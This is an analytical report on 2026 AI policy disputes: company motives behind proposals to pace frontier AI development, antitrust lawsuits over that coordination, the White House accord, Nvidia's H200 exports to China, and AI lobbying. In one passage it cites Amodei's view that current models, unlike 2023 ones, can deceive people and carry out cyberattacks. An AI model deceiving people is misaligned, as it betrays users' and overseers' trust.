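Nvidia is the only company in the table whose position is well explained by its stake in continued AI competition. Microsoft also earns money when AI labs train models, but Nadella sided with the supporters of a slowdown. However, his support didn't commit Microsoft to anything definite, and Microsoft owns shares in Anthropic, so it would get back part of any money Anthropic saved.

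A financial stake in continued competition also can't explain the laboratories' position. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and OpenAI had been until Altman postponed its listing that month. A company about to sell shares normally promises investors the fastest growth it can. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* mentions a more cynical reading, that Amodei's essay was marketing before the share sale. Warning that a product could take over the internet does imply that the product is powerful, but a company that only wanted to advertise that power could have given the warning without asking for legal limits on itself.

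What each company stood to gain or lose from a freeze explains its position better. The leading companies were in favour, and the ones that told NPR they objected were behind. SpaceXAI is the exception, since it trails the leaders and Musk still agreed with Amodei. Renting chips to Anthropic doesn't explain his support either, because a slowdown could put that income at risk. Musk may be sincerely worried. He may also have expected the plan to fail, given what he said about research not slowing.

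### Would a slowdown lock in the leaders?

The smaller companies mainly objected that a slowdown would make the current ranking permanent. David Bellamy, a research scientist at the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models, told NPR that under an industry-wide freeze, whoever had the strongest model would dominate the market. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, said that a slowdown agreed privately among the laboratories would favour those that already had the most computing power, money and customers. Perplexity said people should be sceptical whenever a company asked for regulation that protected its market position.

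These companies have an obvious interest in making this argument. Alvaro Bedoya, who served on the Federal Trade Commission under Joe Biden and does not run a competing laboratory, made it too. He warned that upstarts that could no longer compete on quality would have to sell themselves to a larger company or close.

Whether they are right depends on what the slowdown limits. Suppose the leader's model scores 100 on some measure of capability, a follower's scores 88, and each normally improves by 2 points a month. The follower is then six months behind, which is how far behind Bellamy estimates his institute's model is. The table shows where both would stand after a year under different rules.

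| Rule | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 124 | 112 |
| Everyone at half speed | 112 | 100 |
| Freeze | 100 | 88 |
| Cap at the leader's present level | 100 | 100 |
| Only the leader at half speed | 112 | 112 |

The follower is 12 points behind in each of the first three rows, but it still has a reason to prefer the open race to a freeze. In an open race it could overtake the leader by finding a better method or a richer investor, and a freeze takes that chance away. As in the contest model, it should therefore refuse a freeze that offers too little in return. Under the last two rules it catches up within the year, and the leader has more reason to complain.

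Amodei says he wants something close to the last rule. In a post on X between late July and mid-August, he wrote that Anthropic's preferred version of pacing would slow the very best models "while not constraining those who are catching up". He argued that this would hurt frontier labs' business and help challengers, including those with open models. He also pointed to California's SB 53, an AI safety law that Anthropic supported, which exempts companies below a $500 million threshold.

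That directly answers the objection, and it goes against Anthropic's financial interest, which favours a freeze over a cap. He was less clear in September, when he wrote that coordinated pacing would give frontier developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If the leaders slow down together, none of them loses ground to the others, but they all lose ground to anyone outside the agreement. Both statements can hold only if the laboratories outside the agreement are too far behind to matter commercially, or if the agreement ends before they catch up.

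Leaving followers out would also let Chinese laboratories catch up, which Amodei doesn't want. He proposed measures against copying American models and stricter limits on the chips China can buy, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. China's state newspaper China Daily compared the plan to a club that drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list, Tom's Hardware reports. Amodei's plan looks much more like a freeze for a Chinese laboratory than for Cohere.

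Open-model developers have a particular reason to worry about a slowdown. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that open models may be the greatest long-term threat to companies like Anthropic, and that heavy regulation would strangle new competitors. In July, days before the pacing letter appeared, other leading AI companies signed an open letter defending open models. Anthropic did not sign, as Willison notes, but it published a statement saying it had never called for a ban on open models.

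Fixed costs could protect the leading companies even without limits on training. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. That is $200 million a year, or about 0.3 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter pace. The same contract would equal 40 percent of revenue for a company that brings in $500 million a year. A smaller company would presumably need fewer evaluators, but its burden would still be heavier unless the law exempted it or charged it less.

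### Anthropic and Nvidia under the same tests

Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) accuses Amodei of trying to raise his rivals' costs. A company that adopts a rule alone is at a disadvantage, but if the state then imposes that rule on everyone else, the disadvantage disappears and its rivals have to adapt. The article applies the economist Bruce Yandle's idea of "Bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers quietly supported them because they could sell more. Il Foglio argues that Anthropic plays both parts.

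Amodei's change of mind fits the suspicion that Anthropic's stake in a freeze influences his position. He writes that slowing AI made little sense in 2023, when Anthropic was a young company trying to catch up with OpenAI. He came to support a slowdown once Anthropic was ahead. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes the company as "currently winning that AI race".

Amodei says he changed his position because the technology changed. He says the models of 2023 couldn't deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant extent, so researchers would have learned little from extra time with them. Researchers can now learn what goes wrong by studying today's models, and he thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. This is plausible, and he had been warning about AI risks long before Anthropic was in the lead. But Anthropic's rank and the technology changed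 over the same years, so it's unclear from the timing which one changed his mind.

Amodei said on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making the model act as its developers intend), according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). This is probably the delay that Anthropic described in its prospectus, and Anthropic also had a commercial reason for that delay.

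Its promise to admit evaluators has been harder to keep. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) welcomes what the laboratories have done but says that they are not giving evaluators full employee-like access because they have intellectual property to protect. He supports a slowdown, so he has no obvious reason to disparage the promise. Here a commercial interest did limit what a safety commitment meant in practice.

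Mowshowitz also wants to test Amodei's motives by asking whether he would support an indefinite pause in AI development if every relevant party took part. Amodei maintains that stopping or pausing would be infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. If he said yes to Mowshowitz's question, fear of rivals would explain his present position. If he said no, he would have to rest his case on the benefits of AI and his belief that Anthropic can build it safely, a belief that Anthropic's revenue depends on other people sharing.

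Huang's position matches Nvidia's sources of income at least as closely. He does not support a coordinated slowdown even though Nvidia owns shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, which is unsurprising because those shares are worth little compared with its chip sales. He has told the laboratories, in effect, that a company worried about its own product should stop selling it.

Huang's argument deserves an answer whatever his motive is. Anthropic's six-week delay gives it some support, since a leading laboratory evidently can stop briefly without waiting for others. But Amodei is asking for a year or two, and a laboratory that stopped alone for that long would probably lose most of its customers while its rivals carried on with the work that had worried it. Huang's rule works for a dangerous product that one company can withdraw, but much less well if the danger comes from how fast the whole industry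 is moving.

Anthropic has given up more for its stated view than Nvidia has, but Nvidia has had less opportunity to do so. Nobody has asked it to accept a safety measure that would cost a moderate amount. If a government proposed that chipmakers report their largest customers, for example, Huang's response would show more about his motives than his opinion of Amodei's essay does.

### Did the employees mean it?

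The simplest explanation seems to be that most of the employees who signed believed what they were signing. A slowdown could make their shares less valuable, and one more name among a thousand adds little to anyone's influence. Many of them understand the technology better than the politicians they were addressing.

Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic still risked little by signing the letter, because their companies endorsed it and senior executives signed too. An employee who believed none of it might have signed to please the boss. The signatures from Google and Meta are better evidence of sincere support, because thezvi names only OpenAI and Anthropic as endorsing companies. Employees at the leading laboratories would also share in the gains from a freeze, and the letter didn't commit anyone to a slowdown on any particular date.

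The signatures also don't show what the typical employee thinks. Those who worry most about AI were the most likely to sign, and many thousands of people at the four companies did not. Some of them may have disagreed with the document, and others may never have read it.

### Could the laboratories legally agree?

By June 2026, Anthropic had raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause. That month, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law, which exists to stop competitors from agreeing not to compete, might prevent one.

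American courts automatically condemn some agreements between competitors, including agreements simply to produce less. They judge others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm, a test called the rule of reason. Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a pacing agreement as a plain limit on output, in which case arguments about safety would be unlikely to make it legal. Laboratories would face less legal risk if they funded safety research together and each set its own timetable.

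A professional society of engineers forbade its members to compete on price and defended the ban by arguing that competitive bidding would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence, holding in effect that only Congress, not the engineers, could decide that competition was bad for the public.

Legal suspicion of such agreements makes economic sense. In the contest model, two laboratories that agree to spend less each make more profit, whether or not the agreement makes anyone safer. A judge would therefore find it hard to tell whether the companies agreed because they feared the risks or because they wanted more profit.

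Amodei anticipated the problem. In his essay, he asked the government to mediate between the laboratories or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law to begin. He was right about evaluators, because a laboratory can admit them without an agreement with its competitors, but a joint limit on training would require one.

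On 18 September, six days after the essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies made an illegal deal to slow AI development, mostly on 12 September, and that their subscriptions will improve more slowly as a result. The complaint traces the coordination back to the July letter. The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

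The plaintiffs object to competitors deciding among themselves "that competition is too dangerous". They accept that a single company may slow down by itself, as Huang recommends, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they don't oppose companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Their lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI could kill everyone if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety. His clients therefore share much of Amodei's fear, but as consumers they have an interest in continued competition.

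The plaintiffs may struggle to prove there was a deal. According to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), the complaint cites Amodei's public call for coordinated pacing and the other executives' public endorsements. "Dario is right" is an opinion, and Musk expected research to continue. Gonzalez reports that Altman said OpenAI was collaborating with Anthropic and Google, but working together doesn't prove that they agreed to slow down.

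Proving harm could be even harder. The Legal 500 describes a separate case in which consumers claimed that Google's deals to be the default search engine had held back innovation. Judge Rita Lin dismissed their claims because they had no evidence that better search engines would have been available without the deals. The AI subscribers would also have to show that they would have had better models without the alleged deal, even though the laboratories kept releasing new ones.

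The evaluators might themselves create a legal risk. In July a federal appeals court revived a case against casino hotels that had allegedly fed private data on prices and occupancy into the same software and then followed its recommendations. If one evaluator worked inside several laboratories and told each how fast the others were moving, its role might resemble the software's. Strict rules on what evaluators may pass on would reduce this risk but would also make it harder to coordinate a pace.

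By late November, no court had ruled on whether pacing is legal. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November that a California federal judge had refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the other defendants in what appears to be the same case. The ruling keeps the companies together for now but does not decide whether they broke the law.

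Four days earlier, several nonprofits had sued the same four companies and Meta, asking a California state court to freeze the development of advanced AI (Atkins, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*). The four companies therefore have to defend themselves against one group that accuses them of agreeing to slow down and another that accuses them of refusing to stop. A law that required them to slow down would largely solve the antitrust problem, because they would be following the law rather than an agreement with each other. They would also still have to comply if they changed their minds.

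### The White House accord

On 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's essay, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), reported that the accord covered internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

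Supporters and opponents of a slowdown could all sign the accord because its reported terms don't include one. Audits barely affect chip sales, so Huang could sign at almost no cost to Nvidia. Trump could sign while rejecting any slowdown. Amodei got official backing for something like his embedded evaluators, but the accord didn't address the pace of development.

The accord is weaker evidence that the opponents would accept an audit with consequences. A company can satisfy a voluntary promise with a friendly auditor and a committee that seldom meets. The opponents' support for a law that let the government choose the auditor, or stop a model that failed, would be stronger evidence, because failing an audit could then cost a company money.

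Amodei asked for such a law two months later. His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, credits the accord with advocating steps similar to his own and sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Hot Air reports that under his proposal the government could block both the training and the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Government agencies would do the testing themselves or license others to do it. This partly answers the complaint, made by both Hot Air and The American Conservative, that Anthropic's friends would end up judging its competitors.

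Amodei also wanted states to be able to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to stay liable for harm even if they had followed the rules. A company hoping to capture its regulator would normally prefer a single federal rule that replaced state laws and protected it from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei on both points but doubts that the risk assessments and audits would constrain companies, since the major laboratories already test their models and a company could write a reassuring report if it wanted to.

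The first three principles build on what the six companies had accepted voluntarily in September. The last two would limit training itself, and neither Nvidia nor Meta had agreed to any such limit.

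## What does the dispute over chip sales to China show?

Nvidia has spent years fighting American export controls on advanced AI chips. The United States introduced them in 2022 to deny China processors that could help it develop advanced AI or weapons. Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025) reports that China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 26 percent in 2021 to 7.6 percent in the first nine months of 2025. But Nvidia's sales there rose from $7.1 billion in 2021 to $17.1 billion in 2024. Nvidia kept selling by designing weaker chips that met the rules, and China's share fell because sales elsewhere grew faster.

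### The H20 and the H200

One of those weaker chips was the H20, which Nvidia began selling in China in late 2023. The Trump administration halted its export in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later, according to *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025). Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it no longer needed. In August, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from selling such chips in China.

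Beijing then told Chinese companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips, citing security concerns. Nvidia had promised Chinese customers about 700,000 H20s but stopped making them, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*. By November 2025, Nvidia had earned only about $50 million from licensed H20 sales, according to a summary of its accounts by Game Industry Library (2025).

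On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China in return for a 25 percent fee, according to a law firm's account on JD Supra (2026). Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) describes the H200 as roughly six times as powerful as the H20. Huang later told Congress that Trump had first asked him for 50 percent and that he had offered 15, according to Cameron's *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (2026).

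Nvidia could probably have made money on the H200 even with a 50 percent fee. The company's gross margin is about 75 percent, so a chip that sells for $100 costs about $25 to make. A 25 percent fee leaves Nvidia with about $50, and a 50 percent fee would have left it with about $25. The H200's own margin may differ from the company's average.

The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so a direct government share of foreign sales was legally doubtful. In January 2026 Trump instead turned the fee into an import tariff under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows tariffs on national security grounds. HotHardware's *Trump Outlines 25% Tariff On Advanced AMD And NVIDIA AI Chips* explains that chips made in Taiwan must travel to the United States for testing before they go to China, and the government charges the tariff when they arrive in the US.

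The government permitted the exports separately, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January and replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. An exporter must show that the sale will not delay any American order and that the buyer will screen remote users. It can send China at most half as many of the chips as it ships for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must also test the chips, so the tariff can apply to them.

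Sales were slow to start. Jacobs's *The US formalizes 25% tariff on Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X chips* reports that Chinese customs officials had delayed or refused some shipments by January. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the Senate on 22 April that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China. He understood that Beijing wanted its companies to concentrate on domestic chips, according to GZH's *Lutnick diz que nenhum chip H200 de IA da Nvidia foi vendido* (2026). On 14 July another Commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, spoke of "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

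In its report for the quarter to 26 July, Nvidia (2026) said that these shipments made up less than 1 percent of its data-centre revenue and that it had been unable to pass any of the tariff on to customers. In the next quarter it sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H20 and H200, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

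### What the government has received

We can estimate the government's income from Nvidia by applying its share to the licensed sales.

| Chip | Government's share | Legal form | Licensed sales | What the share would come to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 15 percent | Agreement with the companies | About $50 million by November 2025 | About $7.5 million |
| H200 | 25 percent | Import tariff under Section 232 | At most $3.3 billion by 25 October 2026 | At most $820 million |

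The federal government spends $820 million in about an hour. The $820 million estimate could be too high, because tariffs apply to the value declared at the border and some of the Hopper chips may have been H20s.

It could also be much higher if the government charged the tariff on chips that Nvidia had not yet counted as sold. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November awaiting Beijing's approval to enter, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Even at an assumed $20,000 each, they would be worth $12 billion, and the tariff on them would be $3 billion. That $12 billion is several times what Nvidia had reported selling. Nvidia did not comment on the stockpile, so the difference is unexplained.

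### Beijing's own limits

Beijing has restricted the H200 but not banned it. In July the technology publication The Information reported that Chinese officials would let companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek buy limited quantities for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 chips in total. CNA adds that the officials wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for inference (running finished models). Several large internet companies have since received about 10,000 H200s each.

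This arrangement suits China's chip industry. Chinese chips can't yet match the H200, which is especially useful for training, so importing some H200s helps where domestic chips are weakest. Demand for inference chips gives Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers a large market in which to grow.

Chinese companies would buy far more Nvidia chips if they could. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on mainland China's unofficial market, roughly three times its price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that American rules allow, with a combined list price above $35 billion.

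### Nvidia stops shipping

Nvidia stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China just as sales were picking up. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts about the halt on 17 November 2026 but didn't explain why it happened or say whether it was permanent.

Huang had resigned five days earlier after reports of several affairs, including one with a Chinese executive. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, the US government is investigating whether the executive aided a Chinese spy agency and helped smuggle chips. These allegations are unproven. Huang told Congress that he had not believed she was a spy and did not believe he had given her sensitive information, and Beijing denies trying to spy on him.

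The scandal strengthened the political case for tighter rules. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* reports that officials across the political spectrum cited the scandal when calling for stricter export controls. Nvidia's board formed a committee on national security and export controls the day Kress announced the halt. But Beijing was already refusing most of the H200s, so Nvidia might have stopped shipping them anyway.

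On 16 November the Bureau of Industry and Security had issued an interim rule to stop Chinese companies from using Nvidia's chips remotely through data centres in other countries. The rule could affect Nvidia more than the halt does. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that it might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). By comparison, four quarters of Hopper sales at the last quarter's level would bring in less than $10 billion. Kress said that the rule wouldn't reduce Nvidia's total revenue, because other customers were waiting for its newest chips.

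Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November, after Trump lobbied for him. On 1 December he answered questions from congressional leaders under oath for nearly 12 hours, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). In his prepared statement he again argued for selling chips to China but accepted that national security had to set the boundaries. He did not say whether Nvidia would resume shipping the H200.

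### Would sales keep China dependent?

Huang argues that the United States gains more influence by selling chips to China than by withholding them. If Chinese developers can buy Nvidia's chips, he says, they will build on American technology and Huawei will find it harder to win customers. If they can't, Huawei gets "a protected home market", according to his statement in The Business Times' *‘I take full responsibility’*, and can use its earnings there to improve its chips and sell them abroad. Huang compares this to 5G networks, where he thinks the United States let China take the lead.

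Some members of the Trump administration agree. David Sacks, who led AI policy at the White House, has said that selling advanced chips to China discouraged Chinese chipmakers from trying harder to catch up, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Nvidia δεν έχει πωλήσει ακόμα τα τσιπ N200 στην Κίνα*.

Dario Amodei rejected this argument in January 2026. According to The Korea Times, he wrote that the Chinese were "determined to develop their native chip industry one way or another". He thought this would take them many years, and that American chips would give them a big boost in the meantime.

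Some evidence supports Huang's view. Since 2022, Chinese companies have worked harder on their own chips, and Huawei's Ascend 910C has made significant progress although it still trails Nvidia's products, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. But China set up its national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the controls, so the controls probably sped up an effort already under way, though it is unclear by how much.

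Huang's argument also assumes that Huawei can make enough chips to meet demand in its protected market. Separate American controls limit China's access to chipmaking equipment, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called them crucial in June 2026. If these controls work, Huawei could have more customers than it can supply.

Events since 2025 fit Amodei's view better. Washington reopened the Chinese market twice, for the H20 and then for the H200, and both times Beijing held its own companies back from buying, so Huawei kept a protected home market. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) reports that Sacks himself said China was "rejecting" the H200.

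Huang could reply that the controls led Beijing to refuse American chips. Losing access to the H20 in April 2025 gave China good reason not to depend on them, and a steadier policy of selling them might have worked. But American leverage comes from being able to cut China off, which is also China's reason for avoiding dependence.

Huang made a similar point in July 2025, when an interviewer asked about the risk that Nvidia's chips would strengthen China's military. He said the military "simply can't rely on it" because access could be limited at any time, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. Chinese officials could apply the same reasoning to the rest of their economy.

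Amodei's argument has a weakness too. If China will eventually build its own chips whatever the United States does, controls can only delay its progress. That delay matters a lot if AI is likely to become dangerous within a few years. It matters less to someone who expects AI to develop over decades and cares more about who supplies the world's chips in 2040. Much of the dispute may therefore depend on how soon each side expects powerful AI, a question neither can settle by studying the chip market.

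They also disagree about whether controls have slowed China down. Huang said in December 2025 that they hadn't. But H200 server prices have tripled, which suggests that Chinese companies are short of computing power. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the new rule on remote access "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

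China's progress is weak evidence for Huang's claim. Its laboratories seem to have had some access to banned chips, and if so, their success doesn't show how well they would do without American chips. A study described by the Indian Express found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open models that suggest developers trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy. Huang had said in 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. On 1 December he refused to say whether he stood by his earlier denials, according to a committee press release quoted by CBS News.

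### Who gains from each outcome

The table compares the main possibilities. It assumes that the controls hold reasonably well.

| Outcome | Nvidia | US Treasury | Chinese chipmakers | American laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted sales that Beijing accepts | Gains most | Collects ordinary company taxes | Lose many customers | Face better-equipped rivals |
| Licensed sales at 25 percent that Beijing accepts | Gains less | Also collects the tariff | Lose some customers | Face somewhat better-equipped rivals |
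| Licensed sales that Beijing mostly refuses | Gains little | Collects little | Keep their home market | Face rivals short of chips |
| American ban | Gains nothing | Collects nothing | Keep their home market | Face rivals short of chips |

Huawei and Anthropic both benefit from limits on Nvidia's chip sales to China, but for opposite reasons. Huawei wants time to catch up with Nvidia, while Anthropic wants Chinese laboratories to have less computing power. Alibaba and ByteDance, which compete with American laboratories, side with Nvidia because they want its chips.

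Nvidia currently earns little from the sales it has fought for. The $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips was about 2 percent of its revenue that quarter, and it has other buyers for its newest products. It has more to gain in the future, since Huang has estimated China's AI market at $50 billion.

Huang did not soften his position as China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell. This is some evidence that he believes his argument, but the hope of future sales could have motivated him just as well. Current income does not easily explain the halt, because Nvidia announced it while licensed sales were rising. Political pressure and Huang's temporary absence are more likely explanations.

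The Treasury's share is too small to explain American policy. Even if China bought $50 billion of chips a year, a 25 percent tariff would raise $12.5 billion, which is less than the federal government spends in a day. Cameron reports that Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House's China committee, objected to the 15 percent deal, saying the government should not be "gambling with our national security to raise revenue". Trump did bargain over the percentage, but he may have cared less about the money than about showing that he had won a good deal.

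### What this means for an agreement that relies on chips

Nvidia and Anthropic disagree about both pacing and export controls, but neither is simply for or against the race. Anthropic wants to slow frontier development, but it also supports an American lead and wants to keep chips from China. Nvidia resists coordinated pacing and wants to sell to both countries, though its CEO, Jensen Huang, accepts some controls. In December 2025 he said "we support export control" and that American companies should get the best chips first, according to The Japan News.

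These positions matter because controlling chips is a practical way to enforce a limit on training. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips, and only a few companies can make the best ones. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre, and suppliers could refuse to sell more to anyone who broke the agreement.

Anthropic's combination of export controls and pacing would give the United States something to offer China. If China was short of chips, it might accept limits on training in return for more. But the United States would have to be willing to relax its controls, and Amodei has proposed tightening them. If Chinese leaders expected the controls to stay whatever they signed, they would have less reason to admit inspectors. They would also have more reason to build their own chips, which American companies could not count or withhold.

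Nvidia's position, which favors chip sales to China without pacing, would leave training unlimited, but it could preserve a way to enforce a later agreement. If Chinese laboratories relied on Nvidia's chips, the United States would have a better idea of how many they had and could threaten to cut off the supply. The January rule already requires exporters to report how many chips they have shipped in the United States and to list remote users in China and several other countries. An agreement could build on those reporting requirements, but Nvidia would then have to help enforce a limit that reduced its own sales.

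A government could also impose export controls without pacing its own laboratories. China would then have little reason to join a chip agreement, since it would be restrained while American laboratories carried on. The controls might still slow Chinese laboratories, but they would not slow the leaders.

The remaining combination is pacing with freer chip sales, which would suit Alibaba better than Huawei. American lawmakers worried about China's military would probably object. Inspections would also have to be stricter, because more chips would make a secret training run easier.

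Pacing could make Nvidia fight export controls harder. At present, if Nvidia can't sell a chip to a Chinese company, it can use that production capacity to make chips for someone else. If a limit on training reduced orders from American laboratories, China would become a more valuable market for Nvidia, just when an agreement would require the company's help to track chips.

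## How do these interests reach lawmakers, and do they succeed?

Regulatory capture occurs when public rules come to serve the interests of those they are meant to govern. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses the term only when a policy harms the public and industry pressure helped bring it about. By this definition, a good law that companies helped to write isn't capture.

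In January and February 2024, researchers held 17 interviews about how companies influence American AI policy. They spoke to congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. None of the experts worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Each expert looked at a list of ways to influence policy and said which mattered most.

| Channel | What it involves | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
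|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding researchers whose work shapes policy | 10 |
| Information management | Choosing what officials find out | 9 |
| Status | Benefiting from officials' respect for technical or social standing | 7 |
| Media capture | Shaping news coverage | 7 |
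| Donations and gifts | Giving money or favours to politicians | 4 |

Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They worried mainly about weak rules or none at all. Only three interviews covered the possibility of companies using AI rules to hold back competitors, which is the main fear about a freeze today. The numbers reflect what a small group of well-placed people believed in early 2024, before AI companies had spent much on elections, and they don't show which channels changed a law.

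News coverage has a similar limitation. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) sorted the ways of capturing regulation into 27 types and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. They say their study doesn't measure how much capture occurs. Journalists are also more likely to write about a lobbying campaign than about an official who ignored one.

### Lobbying

Lobbying is the easiest channel to measure because companies report their federal spending every quarter. Anthropic registered to lobby in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.11 million, Nvidia $2.15 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

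Those three figures add up to $5.79 million, although the watchdog Project On Government Oversight put the total at $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the difference to accounting, since Nvidia uses the tax code's definition of lobbying and the other two companies use the lobbying law's. All three companies set records, but older technology companies still spend as much or more. Google regularly spends over $3 million a quarter and Microsoft at least $2 million, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026).

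Nvidia's lobbying spending grew fastest, from $640,000 in 2024 to $6 million in 2025, the year of its fight over chip sales to China. At its latest rate of profit, Nvidia earns $6 million in less than 14 minutes, so it could afford to spend far more if it thought more lobbying would change policy.

The filings list topics but not positions, so a larger total doesn't necessarily mean more opposition to safety rules. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, exaggerated when he told Infobae that all the money was on the side of no regulation. OpenAI lobbied on antitrust protection for companies that share information, which the laboratories might need to coordinate a slowdown legally. Anthropic lobbied on the AI Overwatch Act, an export control bill, and wants those controls tightened.

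Some lobbying has nothing to do with safety. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says companies are also asking for government support, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). They want a say in data centre policy, for example.

Companies also lobby more when officials threaten their business. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to stop the spread of Anthropic's Fable model because of cybersecurity concerns, according to Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (2026). Anthropic nearly tripled its lobbying spending in the first half of that year, to $3.53 million, but could not prevent the controls. Lobbying and regulation can therefore increase together even if the lobbying achieves little.

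### Personal access

Quarterly lobbying totals are a poor guide to who gets to see a senator. One expert told Wei and colleagues that elected officials "kind of have to meet" lobbyists, because refusing looks like a snub. In 2023, 77 percent of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the European Commission were with industry.

Hiring former officials also gives companies access to lawmakers. A top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, took a policy job at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's forums on AI. Cédric O, a former French minister, co-founded the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted it, according to two of the experts. Neither example shows that access changed what officials decided.

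Jensen Huang's bargaining with Donald Trump over the H200 comes closer to showing that access changes policy, since Nvidia got permission to sell the chip. But some of Trump's advisers already favoured the sales, so Trump may have been inclined to allow them anyway.

Companies with direct access to officials can fail to get what they want, too. Anthropic's direct talks with the Pentagon didn't prevent its designation as a supply-chain risk, and the administration was still defending that decision in court weeks after Dario Amodei signed the White House accord.

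Companies may take different positions in these meetings than they do in public. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that publicly supported AI regulation were much less supportive in private. Their evidence predates the 2026 calls for a slowdown, so it doesn't show that those calls were insincere, but it is a good reason to ask what the same companies are telling senators about Amodei's proposed law.

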